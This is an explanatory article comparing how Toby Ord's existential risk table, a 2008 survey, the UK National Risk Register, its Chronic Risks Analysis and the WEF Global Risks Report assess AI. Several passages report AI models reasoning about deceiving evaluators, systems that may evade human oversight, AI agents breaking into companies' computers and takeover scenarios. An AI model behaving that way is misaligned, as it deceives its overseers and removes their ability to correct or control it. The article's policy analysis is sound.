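# AI in government risk registers, global risk reports and the Doomsday Clock

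## What the assessments are and what they are compared with

Governments, international bodies and groups of scientists regularly publish assessments of the worst things that might happen to a country or to the world. Most now mention artificial intelligence (AI) alongside war, pandemics, floods, cyber attacks and climate change, but they differ widely on how much it matters. Some describe AI as a background trend that makes other dangers worse. A small number of philosophers and researchers estimate the chance that each hazard ends or permanently cripples human civilisation, and they rank AI first by a wide margin.

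### Four kinds of document

A risk register is a list of hazards, each scored for likelihood and impact, that an organisation such as a hospital, company or state keeps to guide its planning. Emergency planners, local councils and the firms that run power and water networks use the United Kingdom's National Risk Register to decide what to prepare for and which exercises to hold. Officials base its entries on a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They also distinguish acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as floods or terrorist attacks, from chronic risks, which are long-running problems that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, such as antibiotic resistance.

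The World Economic Forum, the foundation that hosts the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, uses a perception survey for its Global Risks Report. It asks a large panel of people in business, government and universities how bad various risks would be, and averages their ratings into a severity score. The United Nations has also published a perception survey. Company boards, insurers and strategy units in ministries read such surveys when deciding what to put on their agendas. A high rank is good evidence that the respondents are worried about a risk, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous it is.

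The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in 1945 by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project, publishes the Doomsday Clock. Its experts set the clock's hands to show how close they believe humanity is to destroying itself. The clock is an expert statement, meaning that a small panel agrees on a judgement and publishes it with reasons, usually without scoring each hazard separately. It can't be used to choose between measures such as a vaccine stockpile and a flood barrier. The panel writes for the public and heads of government, and hopes to change policy, for instance on arms control.

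A risk budget is a published table that divides the total probability of existential catastrophe among its causes. Risk budgets come from longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. The best known is Toby Ord's, in *The Precipice* (2020). Its readers include philanthropic donors, researchers and people choosing a career, who use it to decide what to fund or work on. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, for example, MichaelA (2020) compared the table with the problems that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours was then recommending. He asked whether the organisation should put more weight on broad work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, relative to nuclear security and climate change. He added that the table mainly helps readers judge the size of each risk, and doesn't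 show how easily anyone could reduce it or how many people already work on it.

### Likelihood, impact and the worst outcomes

Likelihood is the chance that an event happens within a stated period, and impact is the harm it would do. A likelihood-impact matrix is a grid that plots one against the other. For example, a head teacher planning a school sports day might score each hazard from 1 to 5 on both scales. Rain gets 4 for likelihood and 1 for impact, a broken arm gets 2 and 3, and lightning striking the field gets 1 and 5. The head teacher then uses each hazard's position on the grid to choose a response, such as booking the hall in case of rain, having a first-aider present for injuries, and clearing the field at the first sound of thunder. British officials use a similar five-by-five grid.

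The time horizon is the period over which someone judges a risk, and changing it can greatly change the score. If an annual sports day has a 30% chance of rain, the chance of rain on at least one sports day in ten years is about 97%. The score also depends on where the impact scale stops. If the top score of 5 means that somebody dies, an accident that kills one child and a disaster that kills the whole school get the same impact score.

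Global catastrophes and existential catastrophes are both far above the top of any school's scale. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, defined global catastrophic risks as those that "seriously threaten human well-being on a global scale". Humanity might or might not recover from such a catastrophe. Existential catastrophe is a narrower term, which Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This could happen through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia.

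A disaster can be very large and still fall far short of an existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord called Covid the biggest pandemic in a hundred years but said it was not an existential risk. He similarly explained his low figure for nuclear war by saying that scientists knew of no way an all-out war with the arsenals of the time would lead to human extinction, and that he had seen no solid account of how one would permanently end civilisation. His figure is for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, not for the chance of nuclear war or of one that kills hundreds of millions.

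### Ord's table

Ord is a philosopher at Oxford University and one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, he has advised the World Economic Forum, the World Health Organization and the World Bank. His table gives his best guesses at the chance that each cause brings about an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

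| Cause | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
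| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

His figures for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards are too small to affect the total. The row for "other" risks covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments, microbes brought back from other planets, and aliens.

Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% and the total risk at 16.7%, so AI accounts for about 60% of the total. The rows in his table add up to about 19%, partly because he rounded them and partly because adding probabilities overstates the chance that at least one of several events happens. AI's share of that sum is about 53%. Either way, Ord assigns more risk to AI than to everything else in the table combined. He rates it at three times the risk from engineered pandemics and a hundred times the risk from nuclear war.

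In the caption to his table, Ord tells readers to treat the figures as showing the right order of magnitude, and adds that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If the AI figure is divided by three and the nuclear figure multiplied by three, the AI figure is still about eleven times as large. The same adjustment puts engineered pandemics above AI, at 1 in 10 against 1 in 30. Ord's margin therefore keeps AI well ahead of nuclear war and climate change, but leaves open whether it ranks above engineered pandemics. MichaelA thought even a factor of three was surprisingly precise for a subject like this.

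Ord reached his AI figure of 1 in 10 by judgement, in two steps. He began with what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there was roughly a one in two chance of AI agents outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. He then considered how likely such agents would be to take control of the future. Assuming all the risk comes from these agents, his figure implies about a one in five chance of existential catastrophe if they arrive. Ord acknowledges that the evidence is weak, and describes the case for AI as the most speculative of those he makes for a major risk. He argues that the practical conclusion hardly depends on the exact number, and that a more sceptical reader who put the risk at 1 in 100 should still treat it as a key global priority.

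It is unclear which scenarios the 1 in 10 in this row covers. An unaligned system is, roughly, one whose goals differ from those of the people it affects, and Ord concentrates on the scenario in which such a system seizes control. This is an extreme case of loss of control, which means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. He also mentions people gradually handing more power to machines, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. MichaelA could not tell whether the estimate includes these other scenarios, excludes them as negligible, or excludes them even though they are serious. The ambiguity matters when comparing the estimate with official lists, where AI risk often means misuse.

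### An earlier budget, from 2008

Ord's ordering had a precedent in an informal questionnaire that the Future of Humanity Institute circulated among participants at its conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that each type of disaster would happen before 2100, at three levels of severity. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers.

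| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
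| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Total risk of extinction | – | – | 19% |

The same respondents ranked AI differently depending on the scale of harm. For disasters that kill at least a million people, AI comes seventh out of eight risks, below nuclear terrorism. For extinction, it ties for first. Its rank rises because its estimates fall less than those for other risks as the death toll grows. The median chance of AI killing a billion people equals the median chance of its killing everyone, which suggests that respondents saw little room for an AI disaster that was enormous but survivable. For natural pandemics, the median falls by a factor of 1,200, from 60% for at least a million deaths to 0.05% for extinction.

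The survey is only loosely a budget, because its rows overlap (nuclear wars are counted both on their own and among all wars) and the 19% is a separate median, not a sum of the rows. The questionnaire omitted climate change, though several respondents wrote it in. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. They had excluded blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and they expected cognitive biases to have affected the rest. The respondents were also unlikely to represent expert opinion as a whole, since they were attending a conference on global catastrophe.

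Comparing the 2008 survey with Ord's table also needs care, because the survey asked only about extinction and only up to 2100. The totals are close, at 19% in the survey and 16.7% in Ord's table, but AI accounts for about a quarter of the first and about 60% of the second. Nanotechnology, which tied for the largest risk in the survey, is one item in a miscellaneous row of Ord's table.

### What Ord has said since

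Both sets of figures are now dated. Ord had finished his text by late 2019, when the leading AI systems were programs that played games such as Go, and much of his later commentary is about what has changed since.

In the 2024 talk Ord restated his figures for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI but declined to replace them, saying they were rounded numbers and none had "moved that far". He said climate risk was down, because emissions were no longer following the worst pathway and scientists had narrowed the plausible range of warming. Nuclear risk was up, after the invasion of Ukraine and with the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia due to expire. He called the picture on AI mixed. Language models, which learn by predicting human text, are not inherently agents pursuing goals, so he said the takeover scenario at the centre of his book did not directly apply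 to them. He also thought their abilities might level off near the human range. He counted the new interest of governments as good news, but the commercial race among the world's largest companies as bad.

By November 2025, part of that reassurance had gone. In a podcast interview, *#131 Toby Ord* (2025), he said that developers had returned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at tasks, and that this had made language models "more like agents again". He cited tests in which models reasoned about how to deceive their evaluators. Asked whether AI was still the most speculative of the major risks, he said it was "certainly less speculative now", but insisted that the able researchers who think the danger is overblown deserve respect. He also described four scenarios, without knowing which posed the greatest risk: takeover by an AI system, a seizure of power by people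 who control one, weapons made with AI advice, and gradual economic disempowerment. That list is broader than the scenario his 2020 chapter concentrated on, and a bioweapon made with AI advice could equally go in his row for engineered pandemics.

Robert Wiblin interviewed Ord again for 80,000 Hours in July 2026. Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems able to take over the world if they wanted to and to at least double the pace of scientific progress. He could not rule out its arrival within nine months. In the book, he had started from even odds over a century for AI that outperforms people at almost every task. Even odds of comparably powerful AI by 2038 would, on their own, raise his 1 in 10 estimate. But in the transcript, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he also gives a reason that would lower it. He says that the gradual way companies now use AI to improve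 AI looks "somewhat safer" than the sudden process he had once feared, because people have more chances to notice trouble and correct it. He still wants a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning systems that far exceed human intellectual powers.

In November 2023 the British government convened an international summit on AI with what Ord describes as "an explicit focus on the existential risk from AI", and 28 countries and the European Union signed the resulting declaration. Yet the largest hazard in Ord's table, which accounts for more than half of the total risk, has no scored entry of its own in Britain's National Risk Register.

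## The UK National Risk Register and Chronic Risks Analysis

The National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which government departments and local emergency planners work from. The Cabinet Office publishes the register, leaving out the most sensitive material. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. Officials score its risks by rules that suit sudden emergencies such as floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. They treat AI as a slower problem and discuss it mainly in a separate document without scores.

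### Choosing risks and writing scenarios

To draw up the list, officials consult experts from across government, the intelligence agencies, universities and industry. Each risk has an owner, usually a department, whose staff judge how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The owners used to reassess their risks in fixed rounds, but now do so whenever the evidence changes.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* covers a representative set of risks rather than everything that could go wrong, because different causes often lead to the same consequences. A storm, a cyber attack and an accident at a substation can each leave a hospital without electricity, and a good plan for a power cut works whatever the cause. By this reasoning, AI may not need its own entry. If criminals use AI to shut down part of the grid, the plans for a power cut already apply. The reasoning is weaker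 for events that resemble nothing on the list, such as AI systems that spread across computers in many countries and resist attempts to switch them off.

The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario with the help of experts. The river flooding scenario in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) is a flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Officials write more than one scenario when a single one can't represent the whole risk. Flooding has three, for the coast, rivers and surface water.

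Officials score a specific scenario rather than the hazard in general, so the choice of scenario affects the rest of the assessment. The percentage beside river flooding is the chance of a flood like the one described. It covers neither the smaller floods that happen most winters nor the extremes that officials have already excluded. For most hazards, this is a sensible way to decide how many pumps and generators to buy. But when people worry about a hazard mainly because of its most extreme outcome, as Ord does about AI, officials may exclude that outcome before scoring it.

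### Likelihood

Officials next estimate the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is five years for natural hazards, accidents and other unintended risks, and two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because malicious threats can change much faster.

| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario happening at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% |
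| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 25% |

Each boundary is five times the one before it, so a risk that scores 3 is roughly five times as likely as one that scores 2. The UK government explained in the 2025 edition that the top band starts as low as 25% because all the risks in the assessment are fairly unlikely.

For a storm or an industrial accident, the risk's owner can use past records, computer models and expert analysis to estimate its likelihood. Malicious risks need a different method because a terrorist group can change its plans. Officials assess the attackers' intent, their ability to carry out the attack and the vulnerability of the likely targets, then combine these into a single percentage. They describe that percentage in the standard vocabulary of British intelligence analysts, who call anything from 5% to 25% "highly unlikely". A risk described this way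 can still have the second-highest likelihood score in the register.

The difference in periods makes the two kinds of risk harder to compare than their shared scale suggests. An attack with a 5% chance of happening in two years has about a 12% chance in five, if the threat stays constant. A cyber attack and a flood in the same column of the grid may therefore differ considerably in likelihood over the same period.

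### Impact

Impact covers harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, international relations and public behaviour, including outrage. Officials score the scenario from 0 to 5 on each of these seven kinds of harm and combine the results into one overall score. In its 2026 guide, the UK government adds that the most severe consequences drive this overall score. The 2025 edition gives examples of the thresholds.

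| Impact score | Label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

In the National Risk Register, a disaster gets the top score for deaths whether it kills 1,500 people or 15 million. This matters little for deciding which emergencies need a national plan, since both do, but it means that "catastrophic" can describe far smaller disasters in the register than in the longtermist literature.

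A scenario can also reach the top of the scale without killing many people. The UK government's 2025 edition gave the failure of water infrastructure an impact of 1, the lowest score. In 2026 officials raised it to 5, after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than they had expected. Water pipes had hardly changed in eighteen months, but officials had learned more about what depends on them.

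The scoring also concentrates on harm within the United Kingdom, even when the event happens abroad. One entry covers a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies. Officials gave it an impact of 4 in the 2025 edition, one level below a failure of the national electricity network. That ranking makes sense for a government protecting its own residents, though it would look very strange in a list of threats to humanity.

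### Review and publication

Panels of specialists from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the owners' work. They add missing information, point out where the evidence is limited, and help resolve cases where two departments have scored similar harms differently. The UK government says it chooses people from varied backgrounds partly to avoid groupthink.

Officials also give each score a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the score. On each risk's page, lines extending from a plotted dot show the range of uncertainty and sometimes cover most of the grid. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, reported that the 2026 entry for a widespread digital outage has a likelihood ranging from 1% to more than 25% and an impact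 from moderate to catastrophic.

Before publication, officials remove information they consider too sensitive or make it less specific. They combine some related risks, such as attacks on different kinds of infrastructure, and plot their average score. They leave out other subjects. Dowden, the deputy prime minister who introduced the 2023 edition, wrote that the government had withheld information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. A subject's absence from the public register is therefore weak evidence that it is missing from the classified assessment. Local planners see the classified assessment and use it to write registers that focus on the hazards that matter most in their areas.

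### The pandemic entry

The risk that best shows what the register does well is a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which the World Health Organization calls "disease X". In the 2026 edition officials assume that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. They give this scenario a likelihood of 5–25% over five years and an impact of 5. The BCI, in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), named it alongside water failure as one of the two most severe risks in the edition. (The BCI, or Business Continuity Institute, is a professional body for people who plan how organisations keep working through a crisis.)

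This entry is useful to planners. The UK government expects higher demand on health and social care for several years, and advises companies to prepare for long staff absences and broken supply chains. It asks charities to consider how they would help with vaccination and patient care. Each piece of advice is based on a stated assumption about how many people fall ill or how long the disruption lasts.

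Until 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, on the theory that a plan for flu would serve for most airborne diseases. Although officials had centuries of earlier pandemics to learn from, they had to revise the scenario after Covid-19, and they now use several scenarios to assess the effects of a risk.

The scenario far exceeds the top of the impact scale. Half the British population is about 35 million people, and the threshold for a score of 5 is 2,000 casualties, including people who fall ill.

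A pandemic of this kind is also the clearest case of a hazard that ranks high in the register and low in Ord's table. If the chance of such a pandemic stayed at 5–25% in every five-year period, the chance of at least one in a century would be between 64% and more than 99%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics is compatible with that because it covers only existential catastrophes.

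### AI in the 2023 edition

AI first appeared in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023), published that August. CSO reported in *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* that officials had classed AI as a chronic risk, not an acute one. They said it could increase disinformation and damage the economy, and that its "transformative impact" was uncertain. The rest of the passage mostly covered the government's promises to host that November's AI summit and set up a central team to identify and monitor the risks from AI.

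The 2020 edition included chronic risks, but by 2023 officials had moved them out of the classified assessment and into a separate process. Officials classified AI as a chronic risk just after this change, so it went into the separate process instead of joining the scored risks.

Darren Jones, then a Labour MP in opposition, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" in the 2023 register and that ministers didn't know what to do about it, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed in 2023 UK National Risk* (2023). He wanted the prime minister to set up an AI committee within the National Security Council, the group of senior ministers who deal with security. Jones later presented the 2026 edition to Parliament as chief secretary to the prime minister.

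### The 2025 edition

The next edition came out on 16 January 2025. By then the summit had taken place and Britain had set up an institute to test advanced AI systems, but the register's treatment of AI had barely grown. The government wrote that advances in AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks, and gave the same two examples of harm as before: misinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled the technology badly. None of the 89 scored risks was an AI risk in its own right, and the list of changes since 2023 did not mention AI.

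The January 2025 edition added a table of chronic risks, in which AI had one line: "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". Officials had already analysed each risk in the table, but that analysis was still classified, so readers could learn very little about what the government had concluded about AI.

### The 2026 edition

The 2026 register has 95 risks, of which 87 are standalone and eight are linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office, in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, counted seven new risks. They include interference in the democratic process, cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and a "digital resilience failure", which officials based on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024 that followed a fault at the security company CrowdStrike. The guide to the register also lists disruption to the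 criminal justice system, accidental damage to the gas network and a non-malicious failure of data infrastructure, but doesn't list the police attack as new. Together the two accounts name eight new risks, so officials may have counted the police attack as part of another risk. Officials also removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies, because Britain now depends on them less.

Three of the new entries describe cyber attacks. In the first, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, attackers break into one or more shared data centres and steal customer information and intellectual property. Restoring services takes days or weeks, and restoring the information could take years. In the second, attackers plant destructive software in a water company's control systems, and the company needs several months to recover. In the third, an attack on policing compromises investigations and cuts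 officers off from intelligence. Officials gave all three a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

Officials added these attacks partly because of AI. The Cabinet Office linked them to a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI, and Jones said AI offered criminals new ways to attack. The UK government explains in the guide that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and more efficient, and can let less skilled people attempt them. It also says officials continue to monitor how AI affects the other risks in the register.

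Each time the owners of a risk update it, the UK government formally requires them to show how chronic risks such as AI and climate change could contribute to it or make it worse. The official responsible for the risk of an attack on a water company, for instance, should consider whether AI has made one more likely, and adjust the score if so. AI can therefore influence many entries, but the published result is a single band, so a reader who sees that a cyber attack has a 5–25% chance can't tell whether AI accounts for most of that figure or almost none.

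None of the additions the government announced in 2026 is a standalone AI risk. The guide still lists AI as one of its three examples of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. AI has become more prominent since 2023, and officials now describe at least one of its effects with some precision, but they still present it as something that worsens attacks carried out by people.

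### What the Chronic Risks Analysis covers

In July 2025 the UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which had been secret in January. It lists 26 long-term risks under seven themes, from security to the economy. AI is one of five risks in the technology and cyber security theme. The others are cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms, the dominance of global technology companies, and end-to-end encryption. Officials withheld their analysis of end-to-end encryption because it was still under review.

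The four-page entry on AI concentrates on frontier AI, which it defines as "highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks". Officials define AI in general as machines that perform cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and decision-making. They expect AI to greatly increase productivity, but name three broad sources of risk: progress that outpaces safety measures, misuse, and disruption to society and the economy.

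People were already discussing or experiencing most of the harms that officials go on to describe by 2025. A system trained on biased data can make unfair decisions. Someone can add harmful material to the training data to distort the results, which is known as data poisoning. Criminals can use AI for fraud and to produce images of child sexual abuse, and hostile groups can use it for cyber attacks and convincing disinformation. Officials also mention privacy, copyright and energy use, and say that if companies automate enough office work, fewer people will pay income tax.

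UK officials separate short-term AI trends from longer-term uncertainties. In the short term, disinformation could increase distrust of the government, the media and technology companies, especially among people who have lost jobs, and freely available models could help less sophisticated attackers. In the longer term, officials don't know how many jobs AI will displace or create, and they think an arms race between countries might make it harder to agree on how to control misuse.

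A diagram at the end of the entry connects AI to five other chronic risks: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the power of large technology companies and the unequal treatment of vulnerable people. It also connects AI to two acute risks: cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Beside the last of these, officials note in a single line that someone might use frontier AI to design bioweapons, the most lethal possibility in the entry. The 2025 register rates larger attacks of this kind as catastrophic, so a severe AI-assisted attack would clearly belong on the official grid, listed under the name of the weapon.

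The entry doesn't discuss loss of control or human extinction. The remark about progress outpacing safety measures comes closest, but officials don't say what might happen if it did. In almost every harm they describe, a person misuses AI, a company adopts it carelessly or an economy adjusts to it badly. A reader who knew the subject only from this entry wouldn't learn that anyone worried about a takeover by the AI system itself, which is Ord's main scenario.

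The entry has also become dated, since officials gave generating content, passing exams and creating images from written descriptions as examples of complex tasks that AI systems can perform. By autumn 2026, AI agents had broken into outside companies' computer systems on their own, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The government described its analysis as a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of the current Parliament.

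### Why it gives no probabilities

Officials said they left out probabilities because chronic risks are "systemic and enduring", which makes the usual method of estimating likelihood and impact less effective. A flood of a given size either happens in the next five years or doesn't, so one can estimate its probability. It makes little sense to ask for the chance that AI will affect the job market in that time, because it already does. The useful questions are how far the effect will go and what else it will change.

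The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, therefore designed a different method. They reviewed the existing research and asked experts to challenge their summary of it. To consider the future, they used existing government scenarios and held workshops where there were none. They then mapped how each risk might strengthen or weaken others.

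The mapping is the closest thing the document has to a ranking. Weakness in international institutions has the largest number of direct effects on other risks and vulnerabilities, while threats from hostile states have the most connections in total, followed by terrorism, cyber security and climate change. Officials do not single out AI as one of the most connected risks. This is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, because slight and overwhelming effects count equally as connections.

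Within the AI entry, the reason for avoiding probabilities applies best to job losses, bias and distrust, which build up over years and have no clear starting point. But a biological attack with a weapon designed using AI is a discrete event, and the register already scores events of that type. An AI system's escape from human control could also be sudden. Officials put all these dangers under one heading, so they assess the sudden ones with a method suited to the gradual ones. Ord could give a number for AI because he estimated the likelihood of a single outcome, existential catastrophe.

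The UK government also explains how organisations can use the analysis in workshops. It advises them to pick several chronic risks, write short scenarios in which the risks combine, and trace the consequences up to 20 years ahead. In its worked example, AI-designed ransomware becomes more common while a shortage of skilled workers leaves firms unable to defend themselves. The government warns participants against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" because the future will probably be mixed, as the present is. If a discussion heads towards either extreme, the organiser should ask about the other side. This advice is reasonable for a company planning its recruitment, but it steers people away from the outcomes that longtermists consider most important. However, the same instructions recommend a brainstorming exercise in which nobody may reject an idea as too improbable.

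In April 2026, some MPs asked the government to give Parliament and the public the analysis it had done for managing the chronic technology risks, including AI (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

### The separate AI risk register

Elsewhere in government, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, raised loss of control in his annual account of threats to the country on 16 October 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, he spoke of possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the danger of hype, and wasn't forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". The library added that the likelihood and impact of the risk were uncertain.

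In February 2026 an MP asked whether the Cabinet Office would include loss-of-control scenarios in the next National Risk Register. Dan Jarvis, a minister in the department, replied on 25 February but neither agreed nor refused (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said that officials kept every risk in the register under review, and that AI already appeared in the 2025 edition as a chronic risk and in the Chronic Risks Analysis. He also referred to a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It covers "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", including loss-of-control scenarios and risks to national security, defence, the economy and society.

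Jarvis's answer shows that officials have considered loss of control and probably have not dismissed it, since a department would have little reason to keep scenarios for something it thought impossible. The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis might suggest otherwise, but officials have recorded the possibility in a specialist register instead of the general one.

Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact for the scenarios and didn't describe what happens in them, so his answer doesn't show how seriously the government takes the risk. He also didn't say whether the department scores its risks on the same five-by-five grid, or over what period. Without those details, readers can't compare the scenarios with the pandemic entry, let alone with Ord's 1 in 10. The register may have come from the 2023 promise to create a central team for monitoring AI risks, since it does the job ministers described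 then, but Jarvis didn't explain its origin.

Where officials record a risk can affect who prepares for it. Local planners and the companies that run essential services work from the National Risk Register. Ministers and specialists may see an entry in a department's own register that never reaches the people who would have to keep a hospital open during an incident. But a specialist team can revise its scenarios quickly as the technology changes, and include possibilities too uncertain for a document that local planners use to decide what to buy.

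Officials have handled climate change in much the same way as AI. In October 2025, Jarvis (2025) answered a question about climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system may change abruptly or irreversibly. His answer, *Climate Change*, said that the register concentrates on acute risks over the next two to five years, and that officials consider longer-term trends for their effect on those risks. The register therefore scores the heatwaves and floods that climate change makes worse, but leaves the most extreme long-term outcomes to other documents.

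Other answers to Parliament describe research more than emergency planning. On 5 March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the science department, answered a question about how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged that many experts take the possibility seriously. He said that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced systems, was studying abilities that could help AI evade human control, and whether models tend to act against their developers' intentions. He also cited a fund of up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He did not name a body or procedure responsible for coordination across government. In a second answer that day, Narayan said that ministers were preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress in AI, with transformative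 effects on society and national security.

By October the emphasis had moved towards emergencies. On the 12th Narayan announced measures that include preparing for serious incidents with autonomous AI systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He said the consequences of failure or malicious use could become far more serious as systems grow more capable of acting alone. Such an incident would fit the government's definition of an acute risk.

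The government is also looking at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said that even this modest step was still only under consideration, and that the duty to report might fall on operators of essential services and not on AI companies. If reporting begins, it would help with safety and give officials a starting point for scoring AI risks, as they already estimate the likelihood of floods and industrial accidents partly from records of earlier ones.

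## The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum's panel rates 33 broad risks rather than written scenarios like those British officials score. In *The Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026), AI ranks eighth, 30th or fifth, depending on how far ahead respondents were looking.

### The respondents

The rankings come from the Global Risks Perception Survey, which the World Economic Forum has used for two decades. The Forum collected answers for the 2026 edition between 12 August and 22 September 2025, so the results can't reflect anything AI systems did in 2026. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302, discarding those that were blank apart from personal details, took less than two minutes, or seemed to come from someone who had already answered. Only 1,105 people rated the severity of at least one risk.

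The Forum finds respondents through its own network of businesspeople, academics, officials and campaigners. For the *Global Risks Report 2022* (World Economic Forum, 2022), it approached its communities (including the Global Shapers, for younger people), the professional contacts of the report's Advisory Board, and members of the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body. The Forum later thanked the institute for supporting the 2026 survey. The respondents aren't a random sample of any population, and the same person may rate floods, inflation, cyber attacks and AI.

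Of the 2026 respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from universities, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from governments and international organisations. More than half live in Europe or North America, and about 7% in South Asia. Only 11% are under 30. The Forum gives every response equal weight, so the 495 people from business have about four times as much influence on the result as the 124 from governments. The Forum asks respondents for their field of expertise, but its published profile of the sample covers only gender, age, region and type of organisation, so readers can't tell how many of the people rating AI know much about it.

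The survey supplies the rankings and part of the text. For the chapters on particular risks, Forum staff also interviewed experts and held workshops with them. The 161 people who contributed included the Advisory Board, made up largely of academics, and a group of chief risk officers, mostly from banks, insurers and other large companies.

### What the severity score measures

The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". It gives no figure for "significant", whereas British officials publish thresholds for deaths and costs. The report's 33 risks fall into five categories (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological) and range from labour shortages to nuclear weapons.

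For the year ahead, each respondent picks the one risk they think most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale, and the Forum counts the votes. For the next two years and the next ten, respondents rate the severity of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), taking into account harm to people, the economy and natural resources worldwide. The Forum ranks these risks by average score. Respondents can also suggest risks missing from the list.

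None of the resulting numbers is a probability. Respondents consider likelihood when they choose a risk for the year ahead, but the Forum reports the share of respondents who chose it. If 4% choose a risk, that doesn't mean it has a 4% chance of happening.

The severity scores are harder to interpret. The Forum asks about the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk over the period. A respondent might rate how bad the risk would be if it happened, or might give a lower score to something that probably won't happen. The results suggest that many respondents give unlikely risks lower scores. Geoeconomic confrontation, the Forum's term for sanctions, tariffs and similar measures, ranks first over two years and 19th over ten, yet a trade war in 2035 wouldn't obviously do less damage than one in 2027. Natural disasters unrelated to weather come last over ten years, although the Forum's definition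 includes volcanic eruptions and asteroid strikes.

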